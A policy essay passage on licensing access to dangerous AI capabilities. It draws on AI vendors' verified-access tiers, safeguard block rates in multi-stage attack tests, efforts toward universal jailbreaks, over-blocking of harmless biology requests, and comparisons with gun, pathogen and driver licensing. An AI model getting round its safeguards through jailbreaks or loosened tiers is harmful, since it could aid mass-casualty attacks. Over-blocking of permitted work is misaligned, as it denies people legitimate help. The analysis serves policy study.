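An independent researcher who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can rely on a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a catalogued flaw. A small firm with neither has to show that it registered at least a year ago, advertises testing services, employs two certified testers, and has a recent report, contract or client reference. The organisation must also attest that it runs background checks. Applicants for Specialized Access have to show that they are allowed to test such systems and say what the lower tier prevents them from doing. The US government takes part in the review.

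This is closer to a discretionary licence than a rule-bound one, even though its conditions are published and decisions are fast. Meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A refused applicant may try again after seven days, which helps honest people who sent the wrong document but also allows a persistent impostor to make ten attempts in about nine weeks.

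The tiers change what people can do. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026), Todd describes a test of multi-stage attacks in which the safeguards stopped the general model at the first prompt every time. They stopped 46 of 50 trials under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 of the 50, as many as with no safeguards. The four trials that were not stopped under Defense Access matter more than they would in another tier, because Defense Access has the lightest checks and no default limit on numbers.

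The programme's early results suggest that a small number of licensed users can do a lot of good for everyone else. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and only some of the partners answered the survey. Repairs have been much slower. Todd cites Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, who examined Anthropic's public record of its findings. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached that record, and it listed only 202 as fixed. Much of the repair work falls to people outside the programme, including volunteers who maintain free software, so giving the best tool to a few finders shifts the backlog from finding flaws to repairing them.

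### What the safeguards block by mistake

A field licence burdens people who work in or near the field without one. When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but in biology they caught nearly everything. Anthropic had deliberately set them to catch some harmless requests.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why it is hard to separate harmful biology requests from harmless ones. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Anthropic therefore blocks clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but too similar to the others.

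By August the company had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests. People could ask about symptoms and lab results again. Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules stayed blocked, so a drug developer without a licence still could not use the model for the main part of the job. In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 allowed everyone to look for flaws in software but not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic expected this and other changes to reduce interventions per session by about 60 percent for users of its programming tool. But Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the general models still "block most cyber work".

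These mistakes would be more serious with the one-day system, because the weaker model that took over would be much further behind. The licensor would also have to know in advance which fields are dangerous. Anthropic could name biology and hacking because people had worried about both for decades. A system that makes discoveries every day might open a dangerous field that nobody has listed.

A field licence has another weakness that a whole-system licence doesn't. Everybody can already use a system with the dangerous ability, so anyone who gets round the safeguards can use that ability without a licence. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule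 them out. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can notice and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. That is a reasonable aim for preventing fraud, but it is less reassuring if a single use could start an epidemic.

### OpenAI's programme, and the effect of having two licensors

OpenAI also restricts its most capable hacking models. On 30 April 2026 it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says the two companies are converging on selective access, which gives them a say in which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI puts the restricted abilities in a separately named cyber model, while Anthropic's programme loosens the safeguards on models it also sells to everyone.

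Having two licensors makes a licence easier to get, for attackers as well as harmless people. Suppose each licensor refuses 90 percent of attackers and 1 percent of everyone else, and their mistakes are independent. An attacker who applies to both has a 19 percent chance of getting a licence, compared with 10 percent if there were only one licensor. A harmless person's chance of being refused by every licensor falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000. That is quite a good trade if the worst outcome is a stolen database, but a bad one if it is millions of deaths. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since both companies would probably look at much the same documents.

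### Licensing the output

Some people need the results of a dangerous ability but don't need to direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos in the background on one defined job. A business customer can have its code scanned and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model for an attack. A licensed security firm can also serve unlicensed clients if its own staff run the model and review what the clients receive. Each such service needs separate approval.

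This form of task licence takes the least work to run, because the licensor approves a job once and thousands of people can then order it. It requires very little trust in the customer, but it needs a check that the code belongs to the person who uploads it. Otherwise an attacker could get a list of the flaws in somebody else's software.

The same method would work for many of the uses people might want from the one-day system's dangerous capabilities, such as medical treatments ordered through a hospital. It would work less well for research, where nobody can define the job in advance and where such a system would probably be most valuable.

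### An AI driver's licence

Some people will still need to direct the system themselves in a dangerous field, and the licensor has to choose among them. *The AI Driver's Licence*, written when GPT-4o was among the strongest models, proposes that every user of an advanced AI system take an online course on ethics and safety, pass a test and prove their identity. The process would take roughly five to twelve hours and cost little, and the licence would be permanent and cover all advanced systems. An international body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, would set the requirements. Independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit those organisations and check that AI providers turned away unlicensed users.

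The course and test might help somewhat against incompetence. A course could teach people not to give an AI agent their bank password, or how to check its work. But the proposal also names malicious use as one of the two risks it would address most, and the course and test do almost nothing to prevent that. Someone who plans to poison people can learn the ethics syllabus as easily as anyone else, and could get a weaker model to help with an online exam.

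The identity check is the part that would help against malice, because it would create a register of users, but a register doesn't need a course. The course would also take time. If ten million people each spent five to twelve hours on it, the total would be 50 to 120 million hours, or 25,000 to 60,000 years of full-time work.

The proposal deliberately leaves out background checks. It accepts that the argument for checking gun buyers also applies to AI users, but predicts that checks would make the scheme slower, more expensive and less popular. That was an understandable choice for GPT-4o. Letting issuers compete for customers is also a problem, because it gives them a reason to make the test easy, and the proposal predicts that the cheapest and most convenient licences will do best. Audits would have to counter that incentive constantly.

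### Screening ten million people for one attacker

Now suppose the licensor does try to screen out malicious applicants. Ten million people apply, and on average one of them would attempt mass harm in a given year. As in the earlier risk formula, an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, so open access carries a 9.5 percent yearly risk of mass harm. Suppose also that the licensor's check is very good, stopping 90 percent of would-be attackers and wrongly refusing only 1 percent of other people.

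The check excludes about 100,000 harmless applicants and, on average, 0.9 attackers, or about 111,000 harmless people for each attacker it stops. It lowers the yearly risk from 9.5 percent to about 1 percent.

The licensor could also ignore character altogether and hand out 10,000 licences by lottery:

| Policy | Harmless people without access | Average number of attackers with access | Yearly risk |
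|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | None | 1 | 9.5% |
| Screening | About 100,000 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Lottery for 10,000 licences | 9.99 million | 0.001 | 0.01% |
| Screening, then the lottery | 9.99 million | 0.0001 | 0.001% |

The lottery cuts the risk about a thousandfold, while the excellent check cuts it only about tenfold. So most of the safety of a small licensed group can come from its size, even if the licensor is a poor judge of people.

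Screening is far more effective per person excluded, though, because someone who fails the check is 90 times as likely to be an attacker as someone drawn at random. Under the earlier rule, for an attack that would kill 10 million people, excluding an average user does more good than harm unless their access is worth more than $1 million a year. That threshold rises to about $90 million for people who fail the check and falls to about $100,000 for those who pass. If the other measures from the previous section also stopped all but one in 200 attacks, the thresholds would be $450,000 for those who fail and $500 for those who pass. A person whose access is worth $20,000 a year would then lose it only if they failed the check.

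How many people a society can justify excluding depends on what the licence covers. Excluding 9.99 million people from the whole system would be a disaster for most of them, but excluding them only from virus design would leave nearly all of them no worse off, since they had no plans to design a virus. Restricting access to a small group is therefore a realistic way to improve safety with a field licence, but a very harmful one with a whole-system licence. The caps of 75 and 25 users in Anthropic's higher tiers are a modest version of the same idea. If 300,000 people needed the restricted abilities, the yearly risk on these assumptions would be about 0.3 percent.

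The lottery figures hold only if attackers are no more likely than other people to seek a licence, but attackers seem more likely to seek one for virus design. Suppose that only 100,000 of the ten million apply for the 10,000 places, but that the attacker is always among them. The attacker then has a one in ten chance of getting a place, and the yearly risk is about 1 percent, a hundred times what the table shows. Adding the check reduces it to about 0.1 percent. Keeping the group small therefore gives less protection when attackers are more likely to apply, which makes a good check more important.

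An advantage of licensing only a small group is that the licensor can refuse people without implying that they are dangerous. It can also choose the applicants who would do the most good with access, as Glasswing did, and how much good they would do is much easier to check than their intentions.

### What evidence could tell attackers apart

The imagined check refuses attackers at 90 times the rate it refuses other people, a ratio that few kinds of evidence come close to.

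A criminal record is easy to look up and hard to fake. Suppose, as a guess, that 10 percent of applicants and 30 percent of would-be attackers have a record serious enough to disqualify them. Attackers are then only three times as likely to be disqualified as applicants in general, and the licensor refuses about 3.3 million harmless people for each attacker it stops. It also misses everyone whose first serious crime would be the attack. A narrower rule, such as refusing people with convictions for terrorism or poisoning, would refuse far fewer harmless people for each attacker stopped, but it would stop very few attackers.

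An applicant's stated purpose does little to distinguish attackers from legitimate users on the day of the application, because attackers lie. It becomes useful later, when the provider can compare it with what the person asks. For example, the provider could notice if someone who declared an interest in flu vaccines asked about dispersing a toxin in an air duct. This only works if the provider keeps records. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, though some customers are exempt.

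The verified access programmes rely most on institutional backing. Faking a company with a year of history, certified staff and satisfied clients takes time and money. In a real institution, an applicant's colleagues may notice something odd, and the institution has assets it could lose in court. An institution can also vouch for its members. Under Anthropic's discounted plan for laboratories, which concerns price and not safeguards, the company verifies the head of the laboratory, who then adds the other researchers.

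But most harmless people have no laboratory or security firm behind them. If 95 percent of attackers and 90 percent of everyone else lack such backing, attackers are only slightly more likely to lack it. A rule that requires backing would then improve safety mainly by admitting few people. It would also do little to stop an attacker who already works at an institution, and it would exclude talented amateurs. The cyber programme partly accommodates them by admitting individuals to its lowest tier.

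Nationality already matters. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, while it discussed wider access with the government. A version for US public bodies runs on servers that American citizens operate, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026). Such rules make some sense against foreign governments with weapons programmes, but they are nearly worthless against lone mass murderers, because every country has a few and a large country has more. They also exclude people for a trait no one can change, and Mill compared this kind of rule to restricting everyone with red hair.

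Compulsory insurance would put insurers' money at stake but give them little reason to screen users, because insurers limit what they will pay. With one attempt at mass harm per ten million users a year and a one-in-ten chance of success, the fair premium for $100 million of cover would be $1 a year, which gives an insurer no reason to investigate anybody. Even for a customer 90 times as dangerous as average, it would be $90.

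Combining these kinds of evidence would work better than using any one of them. If three kinds each had a ratio of 3 and were independent, someone who failed all three checks would be 27 times as likely to be an attacker as an average applicant. But if each check caught 30 percent of attackers, a rule that refused only people who failed all three would catch fewer than 3 percent of them.

### Why nobody can measure the accuracy

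The 90 percent in the example is an assumption, and a licensor could hardly test it. To measure what share of attackers a check catches, the licensor would have to try it on attackers, and would need about a hundred of them for a margin of error of six percentage points either way. At one attacker a year, that would take a century, and both the check and the system would change many times before then.

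The licensor would not see most of the cases it needed to test its check, because nothing happens whether it refuses a would-be attacker or a harmless person. To tell the two apart, it would have to admit some people who failed the check and watch them, which no sensible licensor would do with a system that can help kill millions.

A clean record is also weak evidence that licensed users are safe. Suppose 10,000 licensed users go five years without an attack. The licensor can then be 95 percent confident, by a standard statistical rule of thumb, that the yearly chance of an attack is below 3 in 50,000 per user. That limit is 600 times the rate the example assumes for people nobody has checked, so a licensor could admit dangerous people for years and still have a clean record.

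The licensor can measure some parts of the problem. It can send in testers with forged documents and count how many get through, although this measures only how well it spots forgeries. It can re-examine a sample of refusals to see how many were based on simple factual mistakes. It can also count lesser misuse by licence holders, such as fraud or lying about a project, which is far more common than attempted mass murder. But nobody knows whether the people who commit fraud resemble the people who would release a virus.

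A licensor can test its safeguards more easily than its screening of applicants. Anthropic could run the same attack 50 times under each tier and count how often the safeguards blocked it, because anyone can write a dangerous request for a test. Testing the screening in the same way would require a sample of real would-be mass murderers, which no one can recruit. A licensor will therefore usually know much more about what a licence unlocks than about who holds it.

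## What licences for cars, guns, pathogens and professions have achieved

A licensor for the one-day system would have almost no attacks to learn from, so most of the evidence must come from older licences. That evidence is best where the harm is common. Teenagers crash often enough for researchers to detect a 15 percent change in crashes, but attacks with germs from laboratories are so rare that nobody knows whether the rules against them have prevented any.

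### Young drivers

Driving tests are too old and widespread for a good comparison between places with and without them. The useful studies are of graduated licensing, which adds stages between the learner's permit and the full licence. A typical American scheme makes teenagers drive under supervision for some months, then lets them drive unsupervised except late at night or with several young passengers. These limits usually end by age 18.

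The Cochrane review *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell et al., 2011) covers 34 studies, most of which compared crash rates before and after a scheme began. Crashes fell everywhere the schemes were studied. In the five studies that adjusted overall crashes for population, the median fall among 16-year-olds in the first year was 15.5 percent (range 8 to 27 percent).

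The main doubt about graduated licensing is whether it prevents deaths or postpones them. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared American states over 22 years. Where a scheme limited both night driving and passengers, 16-year-olds had 26 percent fewer fatal crashes, but 18-year-olds had 12 percent more. For ages 16 to 19 together, the difference was about 3 percent, which could easily be chance. Perhaps some teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the scheme and then start with less practice.

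The schemes don't seem to produce better drivers either. *Behavioral Impact of Graduated Driver Licensing on Teenage Driving Risk and Exposure* (Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway, 2010) concluded that accidents fell because teenagers drove less. This resembles the lottery for licences in the earlier screening calculation, where most of the safety came from having fewer users. Many people also drive unlicensed, despite number plates and traffic police. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has estimated that roughly a fifth of fatal crashes in the United States involve a driver without a valid licence.

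### Permits to buy handguns

Gun permits are a closer parallel, because they are meant to keep a tool away from people who would use it to kill. US federal law requires licensed dealers to run a background check on a buyer, which usually takes minutes, but private sellers don't have to. Some states also require a permit to purchase. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* (Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues, 2024) explains that the buyer applies to the police, who search local, state and federal records and often take fingerprints. The buyer needs the permit whether the seller is a dealer or a private individual.

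Much of the evidence comes from Connecticut, which adopted such a law in 1995, and Missouri, which repealed one in 2007. Researchers cannot observe Connecticut without its law, so they build a "synthetic" Connecticut from other states. They choose weights, w₁, w₂ and so on, that make the weighted average of those states' death rates track Connecticut's before 1995. The estimated effect in a later year t is the gap

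Y(t) − [w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + …]

where Y(t) is Connecticut's actual rate and Y₁(t), Y₂(t) and so on are the other states' rates. The gap measures the effect of the law only if nothing else drove the real and synthetic states apart.

In 2015 Kara Rudolph and colleagues used this method to estimate that the law had cut gun homicides by 40 percent over ten years. A hostile but detailed critique, Reason's *5 Problems with the New Study*, points out that synthetic Connecticut was 72 percent Rhode Island. The real Connecticut's rate had fallen roughly in line with the national trend, and the gap opened largely because Rhode Island's rate rose, which amounted to about 52 extra deaths there between 1997 and 2005. The analysis also stopped at 2005, and Connecticut's rate rose 38 percent the next year. Daniel Webster, one of Rudolph's co-authors, replied that the team had limited its forecasts to ten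 years because forecasts from a synthetic state get less certain with time.

In *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues followed the states for longer, to 2017, and estimated a smaller fall in Connecticut's gun homicides, of 27.8 percent.

The estimate for Missouri rose instead. Earlier research found that gun homicides increased 25 percent after the repeal and other homicides were unaffected, according to Social Work Today. McCourt and colleagues estimated a 47.3 percent increase in gun homicides, but they also found an 18.1 percent increase in homicides without guns, which the repeal of a gun permit requirement is unlikely to explain. If the cause of that increase raised gun homicides by the same proportion, the repeal would account for a rise of about 25 percent (1.473 divided by 1.181).

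The results for suicide have a similar weakness. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that found 15 percent fewer gun suicides in Connecticut and 16 percent more in Missouri. A second method confirmed only the Connecticut result. But *Another Iffy Gun Study* (RealClearPolicy, 2015) notes that synthetic Connecticut also had more non-gun suicides than the real state, so it was probably a poor match. Degli Esposti and colleagues still call the overall evidence for permits compelling, though all four permit studies in their review concern the same two states.

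In later work covering more states, Doucette and colleagues estimate that hospital admissions for gun injuries fell 32.3 percent after Maryland adopted a permit law in 2013 and rose 35.7 percent after Missouri repealed its own. The Maryland estimate uses only three years of data, and the state's rate was already drifting down relative to its synthetic version before the law. Michigan, which dropped the permit requirement only for sales by dealers, showed no significant change.

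Gun permits seem to reduce homicides more than background checks alone, which is the most useful finding for designing a licence. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* compares states over time and associates a permit requirement for all guns with 18.3 percent fewer gun homicides, though the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 32 percent. Requiring background checks for all sales, but no permit, had no clear association with gun homicides. One possible reason is that a permit makes the buyer go to the police, which deters people who buy guns for criminals. In a Baltimore survey cited by Doucette and colleagues, 40 percent of respondents with experience of the illegal gun market said guns had become harder to find after Maryland's law.

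RAND, a research organisation, spent a decade reviewing studies of American gun laws. It rates the evidence for each effect as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive, and it rates most pairs of laws and outcomes as inconclusive (The Trace, 2024). In the final scheduled edition of its review, RAND (2026) reports more confidence that permits may reduce homicides, but it still rates the evidence as only "limited" for homicides and mass shootings, according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). By contrast, County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* rates the evidence that permits reduce gun homicides as strong. RAND's rating seems more accurate, given how few states have changed their laws. But it measures the quality of the evidence, so a law rated "limited" may still work well.

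Changes to gun laws offer some evidence on how much discretion a licensor should have. Many US states once banned carrying a concealed gun or let officials decide who could do so, but now must grant a licence to anyone who meets set criteria. Napoletano reports that RAND finds supportive evidence, its highest grade, that these newer laws increased homicides and violent crime. One large study in the review by Degli Esposti and colleagues estimated that they had increased violent crime by 13 to 15 percent after ten years, but it found no clear effect on homicide, and a reanalysis disputed the violent crime result. The laws also let many more people carry guns, so any increase in crime may not be due to the limits on officials' discretion.

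*Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* notes that guns used in crimes in strict states often come from more permissive ones. Permits can apparently still save lives, because each gun kept from a killer may prevent a death. Stopping most but not all of the supply is much less useful when a licence is meant to prevent a single catastrophic attack.

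### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American microbiologist with white supremacist connections, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Prosecutors had to charge him with fraud, because owning the bacteria was not a crime. Congress responded by regulating transfers of the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it regulated possession too.

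An institution that wants to hold a select agent must now register with the government, appoint a responsible official, write security and safety plans, keep an inventory and accept inspections. Everyone with access also needs clearance from the FBI, which checks for disqualifications that Congress has listed, including serious criminal convictions, illegal drug use, commitment to a mental institution, and citizenship of certain countries. For the most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola, institutions must also assess whether each person is suitable and keep watching for signs of trouble.

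*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) compared scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital germ that is not a select agent. After 2002 more people published on both select agents, more institutions collaborated, and the work did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeping laboratories. But authors left the field faster than before, and the research became roughly two to five times as expensive, measured by papers per million dollars of US funding.

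The two-to-fivefold figure probably overstates the effect of the rules. Biodefence spending also grew enormously after 2001, and much of the money went on new laboratories, equipment and product development, which produce few papers at first. The newly funded projects may also have been less promising than the older ones.

Later work has mostly described the rules' burdens without isolating their size. Casadevall and Imperiale (2010), in *Destruction of microbial collections in response to select agent and toxin list regulations*, reported that some laboratories had destroyed their samples to avoid the rules. Destroying a collection prevents its theft, but it also prevents scientists from using its old strains to trace outbreaks. Wurtz, Grobusch and Raoult (2014), in *Negative impact of laws regarding biosecurity and bioterrorism on real diseases*, argued that such laws had held back work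 on infections people actually catch.

The benefit is even harder to measure. Nobody is known to have carried out a deadly attack in the United States with a select agent since the possession rules took effect in 2003. But if there would be one such attack every 25 years on average without the rules, the chance of having none in 23 years would still be about 39 percent, so the lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that the rules work.

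The 2001 anthrax letters are the main evidence on how vetting can fail. That autumn, someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, who had spent two decades working on anthrax vaccines. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, and the FBI closed the case in 2010.

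Ivins had the training, institutional backing and security clearance that a licensor would look for. An expert panel that later examined his psychiatric records said those records would have disqualified him from a clearance if the Army had known about them. If he was guilty, the stricter checks also failed, because he kept working with anthrax for years after they began and presumably passed them.

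The case against Ivins was never tested in court, and part of the science is in dispute. The FBI traced the spores to a flask he was responsible for. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, agreed that the spores were of the Ames strain, a type that laboratories used in research. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask as the source, but said that science alone could not settle where the spores came from. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made so much dried anthrax unnoticed. The FBI had also spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government eventually paid him a settlement worth nearly $6 million.

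Even if Ivins was innocent, the strain suggests that the anthrax came from a laboratory, so the attacker probably had legitimate access or stole it from someone who did. Screening outsiders would have done little to stop either. More cameras, a rule against working alone and a careful inventory might have helped more, because they do not depend on judging anyone's character.

Licensed institutions also have accidents and lose track of dangerous material. In 2015 the Pentagon admitted that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had for years been shipping live anthrax that its staff believed was dead. Nearly 200 laboratories had received live samples directly or indirectly. In 2014 workers clearing a government storeroom near Washington found vials of smallpox from the 1950s, although an international agreement allows only two laboratories to hold the virus.

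### Professions

Most professions pose less danger to the public, and the evidence on licensing them is mainly economic. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compared occupations that some American states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages by about 15 percent but cut employment by about 29 percent.

They estimate the average welfare loss at 12 percent of occupational surplus, which is roughly the combined net gain to workers and customers from an occupation. Workers bear 70 percent of the loss and customers 30 percent. If licensing adds $10 to a bill, customers value the resulting improvement at about $8 and lose the other $2. Workers recover only 60 percent of the cost of the required training through higher wages.

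The estimate does not cover the professions where licensing is easiest to defend. The Minneapolis Fed notes that every state licenses doctors and lawyers, so there is no variation between states to study. The estimate also measures quality by what customers will pay, which leaves out harm to strangers. A licence for the one-day system would exist mainly to protect strangers, so the 12 percent figure is little help in judging whether that licence would be worthwhile.

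The measured effects of licensing on health differ by occupation and period. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson and colleagues, 2020) compares American states and cities that began to license midwives at different dates between 1900 and 1940, and estimates that licensing reduced maternal deaths by around 7 percent. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) finds that new Air Force recruits from states with stricter dental licensing had no healthier teeth, although dental care there cost more. A plausible explanation is that a basic standard helped when many midwives had no training, while making an already demanding dental examination harder mostly kept dentists out.

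Licensed workers defend licensing, even if workers as a group lose from it, because they have already paid for their training and a state that raises its requirements usually exempts them. They get the higher prices while newcomers pay the extra cost of qualifying. The Pioneer Institute, a think tank that favours lighter licensing, says the share of American workers who need a licence has grown from 5 percent in the 1950s to at least 20 percent. It blames resistance to reform on licence holders and on legislators who want the fees.

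North Carolina's dental board shows how a safety rule can end up protecting a profession from competition. Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats. When beauticians and shopping-centre kiosks began whitening teeth at low prices, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and rarely about injuries. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, some warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a board run by active members of the profession it regulates is not immune from competition law unless the state properly supervises it.

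Licence holders for the one-day system would have far more to protect than the price of teeth whitening. A licensed drug company could sincerely warn that a new applicant might leak a dangerous design, and the same warning could keep out a competitor with equally good tools. Licence holders would also know the most about the system's risks, so a licensor would need their advice but would find it hard to tell honest warnings from self-interested ones.

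### How the one-day system compares

These cases suggest that a licence is most likely to work, and to be shown to work, when the harm is frequent, the test can measure the relevant ability, violations are easy to see and substitutes are hard to get. No existing licence meets all four conditions. LaFollette's earlier conditions concern when a licence is justified at all, rather than when it works in practice.

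| Licence | How often harm occurs | What the test can check | How violations come to light | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young drivers | Daily | Basic skill, but not caution | Traffic stops and crashes | Few |
| Handgun permits | Often | Criminal and medical records | Mostly after another crime | Guns from other states or illegal sellers |
| Select agents | Very rarely | Records, institutional backing and some behaviour | Inspections, though vials are easy to hide | Natural sources, unlisted germs and DNA made to order |
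| Professions | Often, but mostly minor | Knowledge and skill | Complaints, often from competitors | Unlicensed workers and doing it oneself |
| One-day system, dangerous tasks | Very rarely, it is hoped | Records and institutional backing, but not future intentions | Provider's logs, unless someone has a copy | Other systems of similar ability |

Licensing a superintelligence would resemble licensing the pathogens regulated as select agents, because the disasters it is meant to prevent are rare. A road authority that relaxes a rule too far will see more crashes within a year or two and can reverse the change. A licensor guarding against mass murder might get no warning before the disaster, so it would have to base its rules mostly on reasoning rather than experience.

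Testing applicants would be no easier than it is for guns or pathogens, since the licensor would have to look for bad intentions in people's records. The gun studies give some hope, because permits can apparently reduce killings even though nobody can predict who will kill. This may be because applying in person deters some buyers and makes it harder to supply guns illegally. But most people who kill with handguns do not plan months ahead, and someone preparing a mass attack would probably put up with far more paperwork.

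Violations would be easier to detect than under any of the older licences, provided the system runs only on a provider's servers. The provider could log every request and cut off a user within seconds, whereas a dismissed scientist may still have a vial of a pathogen in a freezer. The provider would still struggle to detect a licensed user who passed on results or lent out an account. The availability of substitutes could be the weakest point, since an attacker could use a similar system elsewhere to the same effect.

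The select agent rules are still the closest precedent. They deal with rare attacks that could kill many strangers, allow dangerous but valuable research, and combine a check on each person with supervision by an institution. They also leave most other biology unrestricted, much as a field licence would leave most uses of the one-day system open. A society that accepts these rules already accepts that a qualified scientist may need permission to work with something useful because a few people might misuse it.

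The comparison is weak mainly because the rules cover only what is on a list. Congress and its agencies can list anthrax, and an inspector can look for it, but the one-day system could design a germ that nobody had listed. Even today the list leaves gaps. In 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing ricin, a listed toxin, to President Obama and others. He had made it from castor beans, which anyone can buy. A few years later Canadian scientists assembled the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA they had ordered by post.

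Hardly anyone outside a laboratory wants anthrax, so the select agent rules affect perhaps ten thousand people and barely burden anyone else. But if a licence covered the whole one-day system, refusal would shut people out of tools for ordinary work. With a narrow licence, the research slowdown might be easier to bear than the anthrax figures suggest, because even if the rules made a project five times as expensive, the system might still do it far more cheaply than people could. The bigger problem would be waiting weeks for clearance to do a job that takes a day, especially designing a treatment during an outbreak.

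## How long a licence can keep the capability restricted

A user licence protects the public only while no unlicensed system can match the licensed one. Anyone defending a licence for the one-day system therefore has to estimate how long it would stay unmatched, and explain why that is long enough to justify the burden of licensing.

### How exclusivity ends

Unlicensed people can gain access on a small scale when a licensed user shares an account or a criminal steals one, until the provider notices and closes the account. Theft of the model's weights is more serious because no provider can switch off the copy. The thief still needs enough chips to run the system, so at first a stolen copy would be more useful to a foreign government than to a lone poisoner.

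Other developers can also catch up. They may train a model on the licensed system's answers (distillation) or make the same advances independently. A foreign state could do either, and would then decide for itself who could use the result. Restriction fails most completely when a developer publishes its model's weights, because everyone then gets the system at once.

The restriction is much less likely to last when many developers have the capability, because a single failure ends it. Suppose each developer of an equally capable system has an independent 10 percent chance per year of losing or publishing it. With one developer, the restriction has a 90 percent chance of lasting the year. With five the chance is 59 percent, and with ten it is 35 percent. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of advanced AI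 becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

### The gap between closed and open models

Several groups measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, though nobody can measure the lag behind a system that doesn't exist yet. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days on 3 December 2026. The gap is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared.

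Most other major releases since 2024 came out two to six months behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175.

The research organisation Epoch AI found that open models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This method favours open models, because it counts a match if the open model comes out ahead in just 5 percent of recalculations from resampled test scores. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher raises the average to six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap seems to have widened slightly in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open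 Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task each kind of model can complete.

For a licence that covers only dangerous tasks, the lag in dangerous abilities matters more than the general lag. Hacking is the only such ability with good public measurements. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier and cost less, at roughly $46 per attempt compared with $85. Open models released from January to September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on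 cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

| Source | Ability | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
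| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

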